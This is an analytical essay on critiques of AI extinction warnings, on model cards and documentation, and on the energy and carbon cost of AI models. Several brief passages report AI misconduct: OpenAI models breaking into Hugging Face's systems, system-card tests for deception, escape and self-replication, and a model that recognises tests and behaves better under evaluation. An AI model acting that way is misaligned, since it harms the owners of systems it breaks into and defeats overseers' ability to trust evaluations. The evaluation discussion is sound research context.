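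One of their examples is the word "agent", which in ordinary speech means someone who has purposes and may be morally responsible for what they do. Google describes its AI agents as showing "reasoning, planning, and memory". Technically, such an agent is a program that generates text, picks out an instruction from it, calls a software tool, stores the result, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. A company can use the ordinary meaning to sell its product, then fall back on the technical one when the product makes an expensive mistake.

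"Alignment" works similarly. To the public it promises moral harmony between machines and people, but engineers usually adjust a model to score well on a narrow substitute, such as a prediction of which answers people will prefer. LaCroix and colleagues point out that programmers once called unintended behaviour a bug. People blame the programmer for a bug, whereas "misaligned AI" suggests that the AI itself is at fault. The comparison is good support for the claim that such language blurs responsibility.

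Describing an agent as a loop of text and tool calls makes it less mysterious but doesn't show that it is safe. A computer worm can shut down a hospital even though it has no purposes and understands nothing.

LaCroix and colleagues say that strategic polysemy requires a foreseeable misunderstanding but not an intention to deceive. An engineer may use a term sincerely, a journalist may copy it, and an investor may reward the company that used it. But they depart from this account when they write that hopeful and fearful exaggerations have the same "end-goal", "the generation of hype for the accumulation of capital". An end-goal implies that somebody is pursuing it, and their evidence concerns effects, not intentions.

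### Gain, motive and truth

People who dismiss extinction warnings as marketing often combine three claims:

1. Companies gain from the warnings.
2. Companies issue the warnings in order to gain.
3. The warnings are false.

Suppose a firm that sells water filters says that a town's water contains lead. The firm will gain if people believe it, and may have said so for that reason alone. The water may still contain lead, and the town can find out only by testing it.

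A company's self-interest is usually a reason to disregard its warning and look for other evidence, not to believe the opposite. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real. She expects the company to warn of it with 90 per cent probability if it is real and, because warnings bring publicity, with 60 per cent probability if it is not. After hearing the warning, she should raise her estimate to (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 7 per cent. If she thinks the company is equally likely to warn in both cases, her estimate should stay at 5 per cent. It should fall only if she thinks the company is more likely to warn of false dangers than of real ones. A firm might do this if it talks freely about a distant catastrophe but keeps quiet about defects for which customers could sue.

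The evidence that companies gain from such talk is mixed. Anthropic's public warnings did not frighten investors away. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, its initial public offering on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors may have bought the shares for other reasons, such as the company's sales. The wider public reacts differently. Delangue told Turing Post that the perception of AI was "terrible" and that people were very scared of it, hated it or did not want to hear about it. People who fear AI are less likely to buy it, and they may vote for strict laws.

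In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport demands that AI companies stop what he calls "doom trolling", which he considers hypocritical and damaging to the mental health of tens of millions of people. He compares an Anthropic report about AI agents improving themselves beyond human control with an imaginary announcement by Ford that its trucks burst into flames. But Ford would lose sales by making such an announcement, so the comparison does not explain why a company would want to make one.

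The self-interest argument may be more convincing about boasts of dangerous ability than about admissions of lost control. Some customers want a model that can break into computers, but a model that its developer cannot control is defective. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, some people suspected a publicity stunt. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), rejects the idea and quotes the AI safety commentator Robert Miles, who said that a product that goes out of control and commits felonies is "obviously not a marketing pitch".

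The critics mostly infer the companies' motives from what they gain. Evidence of motive would have to come from internal messages or the testimony of former employees. Delangue does not claim that the warnings are wholly false. In the interview where he complained of doom marketing, he also said it was broadly accepted that "the most dangerous capabilities" were in the frontier laboratories.

### Warnings from people outside the companies

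Marketing doesn't explain the warnings, because people with nothing to sell also issue them. Bengio and Russell, both university researchers, signed the 2023 pause letter, whose main demand would have cost the companies money. Mrinank Sharma left his research job at Anthropic in February 2026, saying that he might study poetry and that "the world is in peril". He blamed several connected crises, including AI, so his resignation is weak evidence about extinction in particular. Academics can also gain grants and attention from alarming predictions, but they don't gain the commercial benefits that the marketing argument attributes to companies. A sceptic therefore has to answer their reasons instead of pointing to a commercial motive.

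In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center had also published the extinction statement that the heads of Anthropic and other AI companies signed in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

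The signatories disagree about whether the warnings are true. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Rumman Chowdhury works on present harms. They could sign the same text because they were accusing Anthropic of exploiting a danger and did not have to agree on how great that danger is. Mitchell's charge of self-interest has therefore won support from people who reject her view of extinction. With this statement, the organisation best known for extinction warnings also tried to use one against a company that was raising money, so such warnings do not serve only the companies.

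It also complicates the claim about favourable rules. In the statement, the organisers accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports their further charge that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A company that wanted strict rules to shut out smaller rivals would have little reason to weaken them, unless it could weaken only the clauses that bind itself and keep those that burden others. Only a comparison of Anthropic's proposed amendments with the original bills could show whether it tried to do this.

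Some signatories have interests of their own. Verdon runs a technology company, Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face helps run a platform for open models that compete with Claude. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount their signatures too.

### Whether AI is weaker than advertised

The claim that the warnings are false usually depends on the premise that AI is much weaker than its makers say. Wolf defended a careful version of that premise in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. The essay replied to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had suggested that AI could compress a century of scientific discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continued.

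Wolf argued from his own experience. He had been an excellent student, good at predicting exam questions, but became what he calls a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. Copernicus proposed that the Earth might orbit the Sun when almost everything he could have read contradicted this. Wolf thought that developers were training models to be good students and testing them on hard questions with known answers. He suggested testing instead whether a model asks the right questions when given the background to a recent discovery that is missing from its training data.

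Nolan (2025) reported in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’* that in June 2025 Wolf still thought current systems were unlikely to make the discoveries that leading laboratories hoped for. There is no record of him later changing this view.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs the next day and confirmed it.

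The announcement came the day after Anthropic's first public sale of shares. It was good publicity, and it was also true.

The proof refutes the strong form of the premise, that these systems are little more than autocomplete. LaCroix and colleagues recall that in the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed testing a program by giving it a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether it still convinced anyone that it understood. Lean would accept the proof whatever the system was called. The proof also makes Wolf's remark that language models had not generated new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts outdated, at least as a description of what they can do now.

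It does not refute his main argument. In a postscript, he predicted that AI would soon produce a formal proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said even this would not count as a paradigm shift. He would be impressed by a model that connected distant fields of mathematics to open a new one. In this case, Bernhard Riemann asked the question, and a human mathematician worked on it with Claude.

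Mathematicians cannot judge the argument's elegance, or say whether it contains the kind of connection Wolf had in mind, until they understand it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Wolf's standard is also so high that nearly all working scientists would fail it, since he estimates that people produce only one or two paradigm shifts a year. A system can be dangerous without meeting it. Breaking into a computer network has a definite answer that the attacker can check, and Wolf expected his obedient students to be good at that kind of problem.

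## Model cards and documentation as a way to hold developers to account

Model cards are a practical answer to the complaint that talk of runaway AI hides the people responsible for AI's harms. A model card is a short structured document in which developers state what a model is for, how and on whom they tested it, and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), while Mitchell and Gebru were still at Google and more than two years before the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

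At the time, people usually discovered a model's faults only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition software did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such software made more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. Buyers had little chance of learning this beforehand from the software's documentation.

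### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card to fill one or two pages. They suggested nine sections and completed an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer writes | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type it is, and whom to contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
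| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon effects, finding cheerful photographs, describing pictures to blind people; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change the results | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera and lighting may matter; tests covered only gender and age |
| Metrics | Measures of error, and how uncertain they are | Four error rates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals |
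| Evaluation data | Data used for testing, and why | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | Data the model learned from | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and steps taken to reduce them | The photographs show public figures |
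| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know, including gaps in the tests | No results for race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or not male |

Companies may keep the details of their training data out of a model card, but Mitchell and colleagues ask them to disclose at least how far the data covers different groups.

To fill in the metrics section, developers have to consider whose interests count. The operators of a surveillance system want it to miss few of the faces they are looking for, while the people being watched want few false matches. A developer can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers publish all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized.

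### Groups and combinations of groups

A model can have a good average score because it works well for the largest group in the test data. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want separate results for each relevant group. They compare this with car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

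"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups, and explains why with a lawsuit that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women lost a case against General Motors over its hiring. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

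Test results broken down by gender and by age separately can hide differences between groups defined by both. Suppose a developer tests a face detector on 100 people from each of four groups, and it misses 2 young women, 18 older women, 18 young men and 2 older men. The miss rate is 10 per cent for women, for men, for young people and for older people. A developer who checked gender and age only separately would find no difference, although the detector misses older women nine times as often as young women.

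Finer categories make the results less certain, because each contains fewer people. If a model makes 10 errors on 100 people, its true error rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 18 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals. Developers also need to know which group each person belongs to, and may have to collect sensitive information to find out. The paper recommends labels that people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

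### What overall accuracy hid in the smile detector

The smile detector's card uses four rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the detector marks as smiling.
- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it marks as unsmiling.
- The false discovery rate is the share of faces marked as smiling that are not.
- The false omission rate is the share of faces marked as unsmiling that are in fact smiling.

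All four rates fell between 4 and 14 per cent. If they cover all the photographs together, overall accuracy must have been between 86 and 96 per cent, because the share of wrong answers is an average of the false positive and false negative rates. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would probably have been satisfied.

The breakdown showed a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for any other group, so many of the older men the detector marked as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the detector missed more of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse group of users, and that further training on pictures of older men could help.

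A group can have a high false discovery rate even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone. In the following invented example, the detector misclassifies 10 per cent of smiling faces and 10 per cent of unsmiling faces in both groups, but people in group B smile less often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People actually smiling | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly marked as smiling | 450 | 180 |
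| Wrongly marked as smiling | 50 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False discovery rate | 10% | 31% |

Nearly a third of the "smiles" in group B are wrong, and even separate accuracy figures for the two groups would not show it. Mitchell and colleagues do not explain the result for older men, but this is one possible cause.

A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lets programmers repeat the exercise by training a different smile detector on the same photographs. The detector is just over 85 per cent accurate, but its false positive rate differs sharply between people labelled "Young" and "Not Young". In a video of what appears to be the same exercise, transcribed by VoiceTube, the rates are about 4 per cent for young people and 11 per cent for the others. The tutorial then shows how to retrain the detector with a 5 per cent limit on the false positive rate for the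 older group, which a developer would have no reason to set without seeing the separate figures.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a second card for a program that scores how "toxic" online comments are. They tested it on artificial sentences made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates. The first version performed badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and the fifth performed much more evenly. A card for the first version would mislead someone who used the fifth, so developers have to update the card with each release.

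### Cards on the Hub

Hugging Face turned the proposal into a standard part of its website. A developer writes the card in a README.md file, and the Hub displays it as the model's front page. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks developers to describe the model's intended uses, limitations and biases "as detailed in Mitchell, 2018", along with the training settings, datasets and test results.

A model card begins with metadata, a block of machine-readable labels and values that give details such as the model's language, licence and training datasets. Visitors can use these labels to filter the millions of models on the site. The rest of the card is ordinary text, which developers can write as they like. Hugging Face offers a template with headings and an annotated version that explains how to complete each section.

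According to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", and developers can omit any section, though the company encourages them to fill in as many as they can.

### What developers fill in

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, made the first large count of how developers use this freedom. Of the 74,970 models on the Hub on 1 October 2022, 32,111 (about 43 per cent) had cards, and the models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used a program to identify each card's sections by keyword, counting a mention of CO2, for example, as a section on environmental impact.

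| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model, and few described how well it worked or where it failed, which is what an outsider most needs to know. Fewer than 8 per cent of all models on the Hub had a card with a section on limitations. Over time, the training and environmental sections became more common and the others less so.

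Mitchell and colleagues cared most about model cards reporting results separately for different groups of people. Liang and colleagues found that even developers who completed the evaluation section on the Hub tended to give results only for a whole test set.

The Hub has since grown about fortyfold. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models and found cards for 67 per cent of them, with a median length of 238 words. The card for an original model was on average about twice as long as the card for a model derived from it, and about 30 per cent of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Documentation therefore gets thinner as people adapt a model for particular uses, even though each adaptation can change how the model behaves and the original developer's tests may no longer apply.

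In the largest recent count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman began with 2.94 million models and studied the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool that converts each model's page into a machine-readable inventory. The inventories always contained the basic technical fields, but information on limitations, responsible use and environmental effects was weak or missing. The tool may miss limitations described in ordinary prose, so the study could understate what developers disclosed.

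Researchers who studied smaller samples found better model cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90 of the 100 cards included evaluation metrics and roughly 60 named uses to avoid. Of the 18 popular models in *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 had cards with some information on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Popular models had better cards in 2022 too, and the later researchers counted different things, so it is unclear whether developers in general now write better cards.

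### Whether better cards change behaviour

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or had no more than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each model. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

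Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 per cent, slightly less than the 2.4 per cent for the comparison models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 per cent (confidence interval about 11 to 48 per cent), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but the experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads, because it covered few models and only one of the two batches showed a positive result.

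Downloads are also a poor measure of accountability. If a card warned hospitals not to use a model for diagnosis, a fall in downloads would be a sign that the warning worked. A better experiment would test whether people who read the card choose a more suitable model, or stop using one for a purpose its developer ruled out.

A thorough model card is not a reliable sign of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected the cards of 500 models by hand and found only a weak link between complete documentation and performance.

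### How a card could make a developer answerable

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for many readers, from programmers to legislators. These readers included people affected by a model that someone else had chosen to use, who might consult its card to "pursue remedies".

Suppose an employer uses the smile detector to judge how enthusiastic applicants look in video interviews, and rejects a man even though he smiled. The card rules out detecting emotion and records that the detector misses men's smiles more often than women's. The applicant can cite both statements against the employer. If the developer had recommended the detector for interviews, he could challenge the developer to justify that. In either case, he would be disputing a decision by a named organisation. Other researchers could also repeat the developer's tests, because Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to evaluate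 their models on public data.

Model cards can hold developers to account only if somebody who reads them has the power to act. A card does not give a job applicant a right to compensation, or even a right to know which software the employer used. Those rights have to come from legislation, and the European Union has made some documentation compulsory.

A list of intended uses can also protect the developer more than the public. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 12 per cent of all completed limitations sections, but in 89 per cent of those for the 100 most downloaded models. Some people who download these models surely put them into products. The developer benefits from this wide use and can still tell anyone who complains that they were warned.

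Asking developers to report their own failures also creates a conflict of interest. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an interview study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended using cards alongside outside audits, tests by people who try to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

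A published claim is more useful to an auditor than no claim. If a developer writes that a model makes errors on 5 per cent of older women, an auditor who finds 20 per cent can show that a specific statement is false. Without a published figure, she would have to establish what counts as an acceptable result before she could accuse the developer of missing it.

Hugging Face could deal with empty cards by requiring certain sections, at least for widely used models. The writing would not take long. The cards in Liang's experiment took about 40 minutes each, so one person could write 1,000 in about 17 working weeks. But 40 minutes leaves little time for new tests on different groups of people, which take much more work than the writing. A rule that required only text would probably produce a lot of boilerplate.

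Automation makes it more likely that model cards will be filled in without any testing behind them. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* now offers a tool that lets an AI coding agent handle the upload, model card and metadata. This is helpful when the software records something it has measured. About 85 per cent of the environmental sections in Liang's sample came from tools that insert an emissions figure automatically, and few developers would have written those sections by hand. But an agent can also write a plausible paragraph about bias for a model that nobody has tested for bias. A documentation requirement would therefore need to cover results and the data behind them.

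### Documentation and alignment research

A model card describes how a model behaved in tests its developer thought relevant to its intended uses. Alignment research is more concerned with what a system will do in untested situations, particularly if it is more capable than earlier systems and can act on its own.

Model cards work best for models with narrow purposes. A developer can list the main ways a smile detector might fail because it can only answer "smiling" or "not smiling". A general language model can write software, give medical advice or operate a computer, so its developer cannot list every use in advance. The card's factors section is for "foreseeable" influences on performance, but people who study alignment worry most about unforeseeable ones.

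Mitchell and colleagues advised developers to test models on difficult cases as well as typical ones. If a company builds a model for a workplace whose employees are similar to one another, they suggest also testing it on children, elderly people and others from outside. Mitchell has continued to work on testing. In All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, an interview about her research at Hugging Face, she described efforts to develop evaluations that reflect how people will use a system. She also said that the problem of bias "has not been fixed", although people had become less interested in it.

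The system cards that leading AI laboratories publish with their new models combine the two approaches. These documents can exceed 100 pages and cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. They typically include results on bias and false information as well as tests for dangerous abilities, deception or attempts to escape control, so critics of extinction warnings and people who take them seriously can each find relevant results in the same document. OpenAI reported in its 2023 system card for GPT-4 that outside evaluators had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and had found it ineffective at this.

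System cards share some weaknesses with the short cards on the Hub. The developer chooses most of the tests and writes up the results, often for a model whose weights outsiders cannot download. They can query it, but they cannot examine its internal workings or be sure the developer will not change it during their tests.

Documentation can at least show the limits of testing. The smile detector's card records that nobody tested it by race or skin type, so a buyer knows not to assume it works equally well for everyone. Developers of general models could document their tests for dangers in the same way, by stating which tools the model had, how long it worked without supervision, and which kinds of misbehaviour nobody looked for.

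Developers cannot list a gap in a model card if they are unaware of it. A smile detector responds to a photograph the same way whether or not anyone is evaluating it, but a sufficiently capable language model might recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The developer could then report every result honestly and still publish a misleading card, and an outside auditor who repeated the tests would get the same results. To detect this, researchers need methods that do not rely only on the model's answers during tests, such as studying its internal workings or monitoring it after release.

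## Measuring the energy and carbon cost of AI models

Few model cards on the Hub have a section on environmental impact. Luccioni spent much of her time at Hugging Face working out what such a section should count. That choice can double the estimated impact of a single model, and it matters even more when a developer does not say where it trained the model.

### The calculation for BLOOM

A chip that draws 400 watts for an hour uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. Researchers calculate the resulting emissions by multiplying the energy used by the carbon intensity of the local electricity, which is the weight of greenhouse gas that power stations emit for each kWh. They report the result in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a common unit for the warming effect of different gases, in which a tonne of methane counts as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

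*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) applied this method to BLOOM, the open language model from the BigScience workshop. Training took 118 days on a French public supercomputer and used an average of 384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The paper also counted two sources of emissions that earlier studies had mostly left out.

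| What the estimate includes | Calculation | CO2e | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the working chips | 1,082,990 chip-hours × 0.4 kW × 57 g per kWh | 24.7 t | 24.7 t |
| Idle power | 256,646 kWh × 57 g per kWh | 14.6 t | 39.3 t |
| Share of hardware manufacture | 7.6 t for servers + 3.6 t for chips | 11.2 t | 50.5 t |

The researchers measured the cluster's power use in three states to find how much it drew when idle. The network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts with the servers off. The servers drew another 64 kilowatts when idle, and training added 109. Infrastructure and idle power therefore made up nearly half the electricity used during training.

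"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model" used a published figure of 2,500 kg of CO2e for manufacturing a similar server. Nvidia did not disclose a figure for its GPUs, so the paper used an outside estimate of at least 150 kg for each. It spread these emissions over six years of use at 85 per cent of capacity and assigned BLOOM a share based on the hours it occupied the machines.

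The total mixes two methods, since the first row of the table assumes that every chip drew its rated maximum of 400 watts, while the second uses measurements. Multiplying the measured 200 kilowatts by the roughly 2,820 hours that 384 chips needed gives about 32 tonnes for all the electricity, instead of 39, and about 43 tonnes overall. An earlier tally in *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, came to 81 tonnes, mainly because it included 45 tonnes for idle power. These differences are large for a model whose developers had access to the machines and published their data.

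Where a model is trained can affect its emissions more than how much energy it uses. BLOOM was trained in France, which gets most of its electricity from low-carbon nuclear power. Counting only the working chips, its training used 433,000 kWh and emitted 25 tonnes, while Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size, used 324,000 kWh and emitted 70 tonnes. On the grid that powered OpenAI's GPT-3, at 429 grams per kWh, BLOOM's training would have emitted about 186 tonnes. Outsiders who have to guess the location can therefore misjudge emissions badly. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM and attributes the gap to its assumptions about location and electricity.

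An estimate can also include the experiments that precede a final model. BigScience's members trained several smaller versions first, and the final training run accounted for only 37 per cent of the project's emissions from the electricity chips used while computing. Luccioni and colleagues put the whole project's emissions at about 124 tonnes, including idle power and hardware manufacture, although the components they list add up to nearly 140.

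BLOOM's training footprint is small compared with those of later large models. Meta reported carbon emissions of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, according to figures collected in *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025). Training Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, took 3.5 million kWh, about eight times as much as BLOOM. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 range from 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes of emissions.

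### The cost of each answer

Training happens once, but people may use a model billions of times. Each use is an inference, in which the trained model produces an answer. In the BLOOM study, Luccioni and her co-authors also ran the finished model on 16 GPUs rented from Google for about 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours per request. Roughly three quarters of that energy kept the model loaded in memory, whether or not requests were coming in. A busier service would have spread this energy over more requests.

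In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) made the first systematic comparison of energy use during inference across different kinds of model. They tested 88 models on ten tasks and 30 datasets. For each task, they chose eight popular models from the Hub trained for that task alone. They also tested eight multi-purpose models that follow written instructions. They ran each model on 1,000 inputs from each dataset, one at a time, and repeated this ten times, using CodeCarbon to record the energy used.

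| Task | Average energy per 1,000 inferences (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Sorting texts into categories | 2 |
| Finding an answer in a given text | 3 |
| Filling in a missing word | 3 |
| Labelling words, such as names | 4 |
| Sorting images into categories | 7 |
| Locating objects in an image | 38 |
| Generating text | 47 |
| Summarising | 49 |
| Captioning images | 63 |
| Generating images | 2,907 |

On average, generating an image took more than 1,450 times as much energy as classifying a text. Energy use varied widely among image models. The median was 1,350 Wh per 1,000 images, while the most energy-intensive model used 11,490 Wh, or about half a smartphone charge per image.

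The multi-purpose models used much more energy than specialised ones for simple tasks. A small model that classifies reviews by whether they are positive emitted 0.32 grams of CO2e per 1,000 reviews, while the multi-purpose BLOOMz-7B emitted 4.67 grams. The specialised model chooses between a few categories, whereas BLOOMz picks each word from its whole vocabulary. Luccioni and her co-authors saw no convincing evidence that well-defined tasks such as web search and navigation needed multi-purpose models. This is a more concrete objection to generality as a goal than those Mitchell and her colleagues later raised against AGI. It is not decisive, because the multi-purpose models were more accurate on average at classifying texts, and using one model for many tasks can avoid the need to train a separate model for each.

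The study also estimated how many inferences it takes to use as much energy as training. Training and adapting BLOOMz-7B took 59,257 kWh, and each inference took 0.0001 kWh, so inference matches that total after about 593 million uses. A model with 10 million users who each ask one question a day would reach that number in about two months.

These figures are out of date. The largest multi-purpose model in the study had 11 billion parameters, and in the text-generation test each model added only ten tokens (words or parts of words) to its input. A chatbot today may write hundreds of words in an answer and generate thousands more before starting it.

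### How AI Energy Score tests and rates models

Luccioni and Gamazaychikov turned the method into a standing benchmark, AI Energy Score, in February 2025. It also covers ten tasks, each with 1,000 queries drawn from three datasets. Every model runs on Nvidia H100 GPUs and handles one query at a time. The published result is GPU energy use per 1,000 queries, averaged over ten runs.

Each model then gets between one and five stars. The project's documentation describes the scale in two incompatible ways, as five equal bands of energy use and as five equal groups of models. The leaderboard fits the first description, because seven of the twelve image generators have five stars and the second would give them only to the best fifth. One very inefficient model can therefore widen the bands and raise the ratings of the others. Among text classifiers, t5-base uses 4.13 Wh and distilbert-imdb uses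 0.22 Wh, yet both have five stars because the worst model uses 27.79 Wh. Buyers need the energy figures as well as the stars to compare models.

The star ratings don't measure quality either. The most efficient text generator on the list is distilgpt2, an old and very small model that few people would now choose. AI Energy Score advises users to consider accuracy and speed alongside the rating, but leaves the comparison to them.

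The benchmark leaves out training and counts only the GPU's energy use. To estimate the full energy of inference, a user has to add the energy used by other processors, memory, storage and networking, then multiply the total by the data centre's overhead for cooling and power supply. The benchmark also runs one query at a time, which makes tests comparable but unrealistic, because commercial services process many queries together and so use less energy for each.

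The December 2025 update added reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some models appear on the leaderboard twice, once for ordinary text generation and once for reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Reasoning (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 546.99 | 46 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.20 | 1,478.96 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,461.61 | 514 |
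| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791.22 | 697 |

SmolLM3, the worst of these on both counts, is Hugging Face's own model. The press gave different averages for the whole study of 40 open models. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning took 30 times as much energy, while the headline of This Life Mag's *Hugging Face Says AI Models With Reasoning Use 100x More Energy* (2025) gave 100. An average is a poor guide to any particular model, since the ratios range from 46 to 697 among just four of them. In February, ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a separate benchmark that also covers reasoning, on newer chips as well as the H100.

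Anyone can submit an open model by entering its name. A company with a closed model has to run the test itself inside a sealed software package, upload the logs and vouch for them. Smart Energy Decisions' *Salesforce Joins Partners to Launch AI Energy Score* (2025) reports that Salesforce promised to be the first to disclose scores for its closed models. Salesforce has since put energy and carbon estimates on some of its model cards, including those for small, specialised programs that match first names and customer accounts. The closed models that most people talk to are scored only if their developers volunteer, and outsiders don't know how large they are, what chips they run on or how many queries those chips handle at once.

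### What developers disclose

Gamazaychikov sorted 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 by what their developers had disclosed, for *Misinformation by Omission*. Some developers published energy or emissions figures, others published enough about the training or the model for outsiders to estimate them, and the rest published neither. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, when developers gave figures for 10 per cent of that year's notable models. It fell after ChatGPT's release, as more companies treated their methods as trade secrets, and by early 2025 most new models came with neither figures nor enough information to estimate them.

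Disclosure was even less common when models were weighted by use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, publishes data on its traffic. In May 2025, 84 per cent of the text handled by its most popular models went through models with no environmental disclosure, 14 per cent through models that outsiders could assess, and 2 per cent through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of them whose developer had published emissions. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers, so the shares may differ among the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that ten companies, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

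Luccioni and colleagues traced two bad figures that spread because good ones were lacking. The first, that training an AI model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes, comes from a 2019 paper co-written by Emma Strubell, who also helped trace it. The figure, 284 tonnes, was for an unusual procedure in which a computer tries out many designs for a model. The same paper put some ordinary training runs at under 12 kilograms. Journalists wrongly applied the largest number to AI in general. It is now far too low for the biggest models. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much.

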